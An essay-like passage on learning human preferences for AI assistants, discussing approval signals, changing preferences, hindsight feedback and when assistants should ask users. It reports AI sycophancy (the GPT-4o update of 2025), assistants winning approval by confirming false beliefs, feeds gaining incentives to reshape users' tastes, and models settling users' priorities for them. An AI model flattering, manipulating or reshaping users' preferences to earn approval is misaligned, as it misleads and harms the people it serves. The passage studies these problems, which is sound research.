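Choices are still some evidence of what a person values. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests, and identifies five factors that make the two more likely to differ. The table applies these factors to the scroller and to someone who has ordered the same coffee for years after trying everything else on the menu.

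| Factor | Nightly scrolling | The usual coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Yes, if the next video starts by itself | No, she has to order it |
| Complexity | Low | Low |
| Limited personal experience | No, she has had hundreds of evenings | No |
| Third-party marketing | Yes, if the company selects videos to keep her watching | Little |
| Costs and benefits at different times | Yes, she is tired the next day | Hardly any |

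The coffee order is about as good as behavioural evidence gets. An assistant that ordered the same coffee for her would be relying on an assumption about how choices relate to value, but few people would dispute it. A pension choice would be at the other extreme, because many people stay with the default option, the products are complicated, companies advertise them, and savers find out decades later whether they chose well, usually with no chance to try again.

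Beshears and colleagues also suggest ways to get better evidence from behaviour. One is to look at active decisions, in which people have to choose for themselves and cannot simply accept a default. Another is to look at what people choose once they have had plenty of experience. The scroller already has the experience, so the obvious step is to make her choice more active. With her agreement, the assistant could turn off automatic playback, so that she has to tap for each new video. If she still watches until one, the assistant has somewhat better evidence that she wants to, although tapping can become a habit as well. (An assistant that rearranges someone's options also affects the choices it later learns from, which the next section discusses.)

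## What happens when an assistant learns from short-term approval

Many assistants learn from how people react to their output, as well as from the choices people make. Coco, for example, learns from whether someone accepts or dismisses its offers of help. People can give approval in a second, usually before the consequences are clear, and developers can collect millions of examples. But an assistant can earn approval by pleasing people without helping them.

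### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter people and agree with them without good reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

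OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this change and several others had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data were therefore probably one cause among several, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so generally.

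Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. Counting thumbs-ups is unlikely to reveal faults in a model that has just learned to get more of them.

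### Approval in real conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has studied which conversations people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user is under surveillance, declaring a user's partner "toxic", and writing a break-up message for someone to send word for word.

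The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

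The findings on approval come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average in all three categories. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across topics, so the difference is not just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code. But people choose whether to give a rating, and those who do may be unusual.

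Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. It stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

The detection method explains much of this pattern. The model that rated the conversations had no access to what people did afterwards, so it relied on signs within the same conversation. For actions, a typical sign was regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who write that to Claude will tend to click thumbs-down. The model would not have counted someone who was glad to have sent a message Claude drafted, or someone who regretted it a week later but didn't tell Claude. The study therefore cannot show how often people regret following this kind of advice.

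The exception for false beliefs is more informative. The signs were statements such as "you've opened my eyes", together with actions that relied on the belief. Some of these people had lost money or ended relationships, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to lower their rating.

Developers seldom train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use a preference model, which is trained to predict which of several responses people would prefer and then supplies the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large sets. The selected responses were about as disempowering as ones picked at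 random. The additional training seems to have removed most of the bias towards disempowering replies found in people's thumbs ratings, but the preference model did not steer Claude away from such replies either.

### Advice that always agrees

The Claude data could not show how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, in which 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were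 more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

In a longer study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. An assistant trained on any of these ratings would have learned to agree more.

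However, people in the sycophantic group reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale.

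These differences are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Their explanation is that participants began comparing other people with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. If their explanation is right, a user's rating of the chatbot could never reveal the harm, because the harm is in how she feels about her friends.

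### Liking and wanting over four weeks

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the updated model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Whether that would help depends on how people's opinions of an assistant change as they use it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured this in two UK trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less, as in severe addictions. Liking is close to momentary affect. Because wanting influences what people choose, an assistant that learns from how often someone uses it may learn more about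 wanting than about liking.

The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

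In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

After the first conversation of the main trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two.

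Attachment grew over the same four weeks, measured mainly by how sad people felt at the end of each week that their conversations had finished. This sadness averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose for every version, but somewhat faster for the warmer ones. At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for their initial answers. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination.

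The evidence about wanting is weaker than the evidence about liking. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. This timing makes the overall increase hard to interpret, though it does not explain why sadness rose faster for warmer versions. Participants also followed a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether they would have chosen to use the warm versions more. The closest it came to testing behaviour was at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent did so, with no significant difference on average between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

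Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by how their answers changed. About 23% grew sadder over time about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. Each person gave only four weekly answers about sadness, so some would show it by chance, which makes the comparison between versions more informative than the 23% figure.

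Talking to a relationship-seeking version of the assistant for a month had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimated effect was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected even a fairly small benefit. People felt slightly better after the conversations, but this gain shrank over the month. The conversations may still have been worthwhile, since someone can enjoy a chat that doesn't improve their score on a loneliness questionnaire.

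Developers who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. Waiting four weeks would correct most of that error, but the relationship-seeking versions would still be ahead by 4 points. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might therefore make an assistant less warm, but it would not necessarily improve people's health.

Giving the model its past chat history had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. They clearly noticed the memory, though, rating whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at an average of 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without. Memory also shifted ratings of the chatbot 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", and raised ratings of how conscious AI assistants in general seem by 4.5 points. But this memory consisted of written summaries of a few short conversations. A personal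 record contains far more, so an assistant that could refer to last year's holiday or yesterday's argument might have a larger effect.

### How use changes the preference

Suppose an assistant offers to talk whenever a user seems upset. In January she accepts one offer in five, and by June she accepts three in five. This could be because the assistant has become better at recognising when she wants to talk, but the earlier conversations may also have changed what she wants. If they have, her acceptance rate is partly a measure of the assistant's own influence.

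Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether such changes occur. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

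The result is less alarming once we include people's first choices. Based on the group sizes Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the people who talked to the AI had initially wanted AI, so their preference barely rose. Among those who talked to a person, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The questions asked before and after the conversation were not identical, but most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people finding a stranger better company than they had feared. They found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected.

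A longer study conducted with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. The table shows the share who would choose AI.

| Assigned topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
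| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |

Over the same month, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the difference between rows suggests that personal conversations changed people's preferences and that using ChatGPT for other purposes did not. The size of the change is less certain because Shi and colleagues analysed only those of the 2,539 participants who kept up with the daily tasks and surveys, and people who disliked talking to ChatGPT may have been more likely to give up. The study also recorded what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

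A change like this may be an improvement. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human but got the AI afterwards thought it offered more emotional support than they had expected. If they had underestimated it, their new preference is based on a more accurate expectation. But if the AI made ordinary friends seem like hard work, as the study of sycophantic advice suggests it might, most people would call the change a loss. The assistant would record the same rise in accepted offers in both cases.

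### A formal account of influenceable preferences

Most preference inference methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can affect both the world and θ. To say which course of action is best, one must first choose which state's reward function to use in evaluating them.

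Suppose the scroller's assistant can line up videos every night or leave her alone. In January she rates a night of videos at −1 and a night without them at 0. After 20 nights of videos her taste changes, and from then on she rates a night of videos at +2. The assistant is planning for 100 nights.

| Who judges each night | Formula | Videos every night | Leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person she was at the start | Σ R_θ₀ | 100 × (−1) = −100 | 0 |
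| The person she is that night | Σ R_θₜ | 20 × (−1) + 80 × 2 = 140 | 0 |
| The person she is at the end | Σ R_θ_H | 100 × 2 = 200 | 0 |

An assistant that adds up her approval night by night has a reason to change her taste, because 20 nights she dislikes lead to 80 she likes. If it goes by her approval at the end, it has an even stronger reason, because by then she also approves of the nights she disliked at the time. She would object only if asked in January, before her taste changed. But always following her original taste also has a drawback, since an assistant that first met her when she loved videos would keep supplying them after she had sincerely changed her mind.

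We could tell the same story about piano lessons, with 20 miserable evenings followed by 80 enjoyable ones, and most people would be grateful for an assistant that kept them practising. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example, in which changing the story makes an objectionable influence welcome but leaves the mathematics the same. We therefore cannot tell from a record of the scroller's ratings whether the assistant has corrupted or educated her taste.

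Carroll and colleagues apply this analysis to feeds that rank posts by engagement. When developers train such a feed by reinforcement learning, they usually count each click as a reward, so the feed learns to show what the person approves of at that moment. The scroller's stated wish to scroll less has no effect on the training unless it affects her clicks.

How far ahead the feed plans also matters. A feed that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, even if it disappoints people and they click less later. Planning further ahead takes those lost clicks into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring it, but it can also make changing people worthwhile. In the scroller's case, the 20 bad nights are worthwhile only if the assistant plans more than 30 nights ahead, because the first 10 good nights only make up for them. No planning horizon removes every incentive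 to influence people. These results describe what an ideal optimiser would do, and a real feed may never find such a strategy.

The paper compares eight possible objectives, including the three in the table. One of the more cautious ones lets the AI act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This would protect the scroller, because her January self would veto the videos, but her January self would also veto the piano lessons. All eight objectives either encourage some undesirable influence or forbid so much that the AI could do almost nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

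### Feedback after the consequences

Some of these problems arise because people give approval too early. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing people the consequences first. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A user asks a chatbot about some products and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the user discovering that the new television lacks 8K resolution.
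3. An evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, compares two such conversations in the light of their outcomes.
4. Developers train the chatbot to behave as it did in the conversation the evaluator preferred.

With ordinary feedback, the evaluator must guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its score by making that guess too optimistic. Hindsight feedback removes this incentive because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as its errors are unrelated to the chatbot's answers.

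They trained small models both ways, using a larger language model to play the users and simulate the outcomes. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. They then tested two of the trained models on 200 people in an imaginary shop. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot to find out which products met it. People rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after learning whether the product they had bought met the requirement.

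| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a purchase was −1 if the product did not meet the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product. Training on hindsight was much better by every measure except the first, which is the only one a thumbs-up button would have recorded.

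The benefits also extended beyond shopping. One of the models, trained only on shopping conversations, scored 0.50 on hallucination tests (higher is better), up from 0.44 before training. When trained on immediate feedback instead, the same model scored 0.43.

This is strong evidence that hindsight discourages a chatbot from lying about a television. But an AI system can also win approval by changing what people want, and hindsight only addresses misleading them about what will happen. Nobody's preferences could change in the shopping study because the researchers assigned the requirements, but preferences can change in ordinary life. Carroll and colleagues warn that approval given at the end leaves an AI free to influence people as long as they end up pleased. Hindsight would also have done little for the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and were still grateful after acting on them.

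### The errors of memory that hindsight brings back

In the shopping study, people learned a single fact and gave their rating straight away. Most advice takes longer to judge. If an assistant recommends a two-week holiday and asks about it a month later, the user's answer reflects remembered utility, including its errors.

Because of peak-end effects, an assistant that learned from ratings given after a trip could find that a spectacular last evening raises them with less effort than ten better days would. Duration neglect would make it too willing to accept long dull stretches, such as a cheap flight with a seven-hour wait, if the rest of the trip was memorable.

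Misremembered forecasts could also protect a dishonest assistant. Suppose an assistant's enthusiasm leads someone to expect a holiday to be a 9 out of 10, and it turns out to be a 6. If she now remembers expecting a 7, the assistant's exaggeration will seem much smaller than it was, and she may barely lower the assistant's rating, even though hindsight feedback was meant to penalize this kind of exaggeration.

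Simulation avoids the wait, so memories don't have time to fade, but it brings back prediction errors. An evaluator who reads that a user's new flat has a small kitchen has to imagine how much the kitchen will bother her, and may overestimate it just as people overestimate the effect of moving to California. A language model used as the evaluator may have learned the same bias from human writing.

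A personal record can help with the parts of hindsight that do not depend on feelings. If the assistant keeps its original advice, it can check whether the hotel it recommended was ten minutes from the beach, what the trip cost and how long the user waited at the airport. Her saved forecast and a few ratings from the trip would help with the parts that do depend on feelings. These checks would catch an assistant that had oversold the hotel, but not one that had gradually taught her to prefer the holidays it was best at arranging.

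## Which signal should decide when they conflict

An assistant that never tried to change anyone's tastes would still have to decide what to do when a person's signals conflict. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which signal is the best evidence about a particular fact, such as how an evening felt. The second is which signal has authority, meaning that the assistant should act on it even if other signals disagree.

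In medicine, who has the best evidence and who decides are separate questions. A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment would give her the most comfortable year, but the patient decides whether to have it, even though her refusal is weak evidence about comfort. For the clubgoer in an earlier section, ratings made during the evening are the best evidence of how it felt, and her later verdict is the best evidence of whether she will go back. Neither fact determines which evening the assistant should book next. A longer log of her behaviour would not determine it either, since, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone is compatible with any values.

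### Momentary affect

The argument for letting momentary affect decide has three premises:

1. What finally matters in a person's life is how it feels to live it.
2. Feelings at the time show this directly, while memories, forecasts and choices are only estimates of it, with known errors.
3. When an estimate disagrees with the thing it estimates, we should go by the thing itself.

Kahneman came close to this position in 1999 with his notion of "objective happiness", the total of a person's momentary affect over a period. It is objective in that an observer calculates the total by fixed rules, whatever the person thinks of the result. He did not accept the first premise, because he treated happiness as one important part of well-being, not the whole of it. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* that Kahneman thought the pleasures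 and pains of remembering must count too, so a good memory adds to the total each time someone enjoys it.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova objected in 2005 that such a measure can ignore the person's own view of which feelings matter. Someone might enjoy laughing along while colleagues mock her friend, then feel ashamed that evening. She remembers the enjoyment accurately but now thinks it was worth nothing. Her objective happiness still includes it in full.

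Robert Nozick attacked the first premise in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. If feelings were all that mattered, everyone should plug in for life. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they already have. The case is also so far from ordinary life that it is hard to know how much weight to give our reactions.

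Kahneman later retreated from his earlier position. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, quotes Kahneman's view that a theory of well-being "that ignores what people want cannot be sustained". UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* quotes a 2018 interview in which he explained why he gave up happiness research. He said people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that this leads them in quite different directions from maximising happiness.

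This was a change of mind about what people want, and someone who accepts the first premise can answer that people want the wrong thing. An assistant could hardly act on that answer, because it would have to work against its user's aims based on a philosophical theory she rejects.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, measured how often people would do this in more ordinary situations than Nozick's. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Each scenario offered two options, such as a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or one that paid $140,000 and left time for only 6. Most participants said both which option would make them happier, or more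 satisfied with their lives, and which they would choose.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time, so about one choice in six went against the person's own forecast. Agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the scenario, the people and the wording. Expected well-being was by far the best single predictor of what people chose. Of the other considerations, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped most to explain their choices.

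Some of the disagreement must come from careless answers. To estimate how much, Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey again weeks or months later, and their main results held up. But the choices were hypothetical, and the questions were about general happiness and life satisfaction, so the survey does not test Kahneman's total directly. A later study by the same group, described in UCLA Anderson Review, involved a real decision. Students from 23 medical schools had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. Their rankings matched their expected happiness about 70% to 80% of the time, and some students had prioritized prestige or their spouse's preferred location.

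These departures are not necessarily mistakes. *Ecological Engineering* treats people's strong preference for income as a sign that they overestimate how happy it will make them. Forecasting errors cannot be the whole explanation, because in a study by Benjamin and colleagues, people chose the better-paid option more often than they expected it to make them happier. They may have given money too much weight, but someone who takes the better-paid job to help her parents has not miscalculated anything.

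Choices and expected well-being agreed least in the scenarios modelled on students' important decisions. If those answers generalize, an assistant that aimed only at happiness would go against its users' choices most often on the decisions they cared about most.

### Remembered utility

A person may remember an afternoon for decades and use the memory to decide what to do next. On one view, which Russell is sympathetic to, this memory should therefore count, rather than how the afternoon felt at the time. He writes that an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam can carry someone through years of drudgery, and that her remembering self is presumably the best judge of what she will remember. He also sees nothing irrational in preferring a sequence of feelings such as 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 to a steady 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, although the first adds up to 40 and the second to 50.

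His other example is someone who has tried both Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi. He argues that it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure added up to a higher total for Coke. He is surely right. But the example supports her authority over what she drinks and leaves open whether she remembers the two drinks accurately, so she might be interested to see the readings.

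People also systematically overestimate how much they will look back on their experiences, according to *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017). Their desire to look back doesn't fade, but the experience comes to mind less often, so they forget to. The further they fell short of how much they had expected to look back, the more their satisfaction with the experience declined. Physical reminders narrowed the gap, and an assistant with a personal record could supply many reminders.

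This view has more difficulty with Broome's question about whether a doctor should prolong the pain of a colonoscopy to give the patient a better memory of it. If remembered utility has authority, the doctor should do so whenever the memory improves enough. An assistant would face similar choices. Booking a good dinner for the last night of a dismal trip is harmless, because the dinner is pleasant at the time as well as in memory. But adding an extra day that is tedious, though less dismal than the others, would improve only the memory, and few travellers would want an assistant to do this without telling them.

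In 1991, the philosopher David Velleman gave a better reason for trusting hindsight. He argued that a life that begins badly and improves can be better than one that begins well and declines, even if their moments add up to the same total well-being. Later events can change what earlier ones meant. Ten unhappy years of marriage contribute something if the couple learn from them and then live contentedly together, but those years may seem wasted if the couple divorce and are just as content with other people.

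Velleman's argument supports a considered judgement about how events fit together, but not a rating that rises because the band played well in the last half-hour. Both can produce the same cheerful answer to "How was it?", so to tell them apart, an assistant has to ask why the person gave that answer.

### Choice

Judged only as evidence, choice is a weak candidate because it inherits errors from both forecasts and memories. Its defenders mainly argue that a person is entitled to run her own life, that she does so by choosing, and that knowing better does not give someone else the right to choose for her. This argument does not depend on her choices being good for her.

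Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, draws on Kant to consider a person who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would do her good. Wright worries that an assistant built to satisfy her preferences would decide that she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into it. A Kantian assistant would respect the refusal first and only then offer to help with the fear.

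Addiction and other compulsions are a problem for this view because the person's choices conflict with one another. In the Greek legend, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Russell uses the legend to illustrate the problem of changing preferences, and notes that Ulysses wanted his crew to respect his initial ones. Most people would probably say that the crew should follow the order, but respect for choice alone does not justify this, since the order and the begging are both Ulysses' choices. There must be a further reason to favour the order, such as that he gave it with a clear head and with this situation in mind.

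What a person would choose can also differ from what she would like someone else to choose for her. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, discuss Norma, who must divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes that somebody would decide for her and give her everything. An assistant that had learned from her choices would split the money too, and she would be disappointed. Asking whether she would like to hand over the decision does not help, because she would feel responsible for that choice as well.

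Let U(X, x) be a person's utility from choosing x out of a set of options X. If we add any amount W(X) that depends only on the set, she still makes the same choice from every set, so we cannot infer W from her choices. W can include guilt, pride and the anxiety of having to decide. In an online experiment on dividing money, Bernheim and colleagues estimated that people were better off with a given division when a computer had picked it than when they had picked it themselves. An assistant could therefore predict someone's choices perfectly and still misjudge what she would like it to do on her behalf.

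### Reflective judgement

The fourth position tries to keep the person's authority while removing her mistakes:

1. Forecasts, memories and choices go wrong in ways that people would want to correct if they knew.
2. Someone who considers the relevant facts, including her own past reactions, corrects many of these errors and arrives at what she really prefers.
3. That preference is hers, so acting on it does not impose anyone else's idea of a good life.
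4. An assistant should therefore act on what she would endorse after reflection.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns this into a condition on an assistant's behaviour. It scores a course of events τ by D(τ; θ_T), how much the person supports τ when judging by θ_T, her preferences at the end. This condition alone would allow the assistant in the previous section to teach the scroller to love videos, since by the end she is glad of it. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on when the person judges, and mentions requiring her endorsement over a longer period as an alternative.

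The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden disputed the second premise in 2016. They argued that behavioural economists often picture a rational chooser inside each person, whose choices are distorted by psychological errors, and assume that removing the errors would reveal consistent preferences. Psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner chooser. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. With perfect information and unlimited concentration, she might still want whichever she saw first, without making any error of reasoning that reflection could correct.

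Some important choices may also lack an answer until the person makes them. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. She may think neither career is better without thinking they are equal, since a slightly higher salary in one would not settle the choice. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Villiger suggests that she can create a new reason to choose one career by committing herself to it. If she commits to medicine, an observer of her later behaviour could not tell her from someone who had preferred it all along. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses conversations with a language model to help people work out what they want, likewise assumes that preferences in new situations form during reflection.

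This is a serious objection to an assistant that predicts what its user would endorse and acts on the prediction. If reflection partly creates the answer, there may be nothing yet to predict. The objection is much weaker against an assistant that helps the user reflect and then follows her decision. Her decision has authority because she made it herself after seeing the facts, even if she would have decided differently last week. But this assistant has to ask her, and how it presents the facts can influence her answer.

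### Proposals from AI researchers and developers

Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences over whole future lives. He imagines someone watching two films, each showing a life she might lead, and saying which she prefers. Smaller choices are only indirect evidence of such preferences, because people make them with little idea of what will follow. For example, few school-leavers asked to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner know how they would feel about working in coal dust. A whole life includes both experiences and memories of them, so a preference between lives can give some weight to both Kahneman's "experiencing self" and his "remembering self".

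Nobody can watch the films, so the machine can never be certain of the answer, which Russell sees as an advantage. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Human Compatible*, he explained that a machine certain of its objective would never ask permission, whereas one that was uncertain would check first and let people switch it off. Armstrong's argument did not worry him much either. He argued that it would make no sense to insist that a chess champion wanted to win if he resigned every time he could win in one move. Russell therefore assumes that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and uses those cases as a starting point. This assumption is reasonable for chess, but none of the scroller's evening choices is as obvious as taking a win in one move.

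Russell also considers people who want their own preferences to change. He argues that someone who wishes she wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake, but lacks the ability to act on that preference. The same could be true of the scroller. For deeper changes in preferences, he suggests that machines learn which processes of change a person accepts, such as travel, debate or time alone to think, without aiming at a particular result.

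Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an assistant's task is to satisfy preferences, partly because some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They argue that an assistant should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which the people affected should help set. A good accountant, for example, carries out the client's instructions, refuses to break the law and warns against bad investments without estimating the client's utility function. This seems a sensible model for much of what assistants do, but someone still has to write the norm for a user who resolves to do one thing and then does another.

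Developers have moved towards reflective judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable when users would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming. After the sycophancy episode of 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a different standard, because a person can be satisfied for years with something she would reject if she thought about it.

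### When an assistant should ask

Asking is worth the trouble when it prevents enough harm. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, q the chance that it will still be wrong after asking, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of the question. The assistant should ask if:

(p − q) × L > c

Suppose c is 0.5, on the same scale as L.

| Decision | p | q | L | (p − q) × L | Ask? |
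|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual coffee | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | No |
| A non-refundable holiday | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Scrolling, for one night | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Scrolling, for the next 30 nights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Yes |

The last two rows suggest that one proper conversation a month is better than a reminder every night. They also show why an assistant should save the user's answer.

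The formula assumes that the assistant can recognise a wrong decision, but what counts as wrong depends on which signal it uses as the standard. The formula also values questions only for the information they provide, although they also let people grant or refuse permission. An assistant that is 99% sure its user would like her phone locked at eleven should still ask before locking it.

Current models do not reliably leave such decisions to the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests models on 20 questions whose answers depend on a person's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When the models' stored memories of the user were neutral, they recommended an option without explaining the trade-off in only 0–3% of answers. After the researchers planted a preference in memory, DeepSeek did so in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%. Even a stored liking for short answers had this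 effect in 38% of Gemini's answers and 33% of DeepSeek's, although a user who wants brief replies has not asked the assistant to settle her priorities. Producing the answer in two stages cut DeepSeek's rate from 60% to 15% in one comparison.

People's answers can be wrong too, which is why q is above zero. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people tended to say they wanted AI help with urgent emails, but urgency did not explain which emails they preferred help with. Wanting to save mental effort explained their preferences better. The paper suggests that people cite urgency because stressful deadlines are easy to remember and "I want to avoid thinking" sounds unprofessional. An assistant will probably learn more by asking about two particular emails than asking for a general policy.

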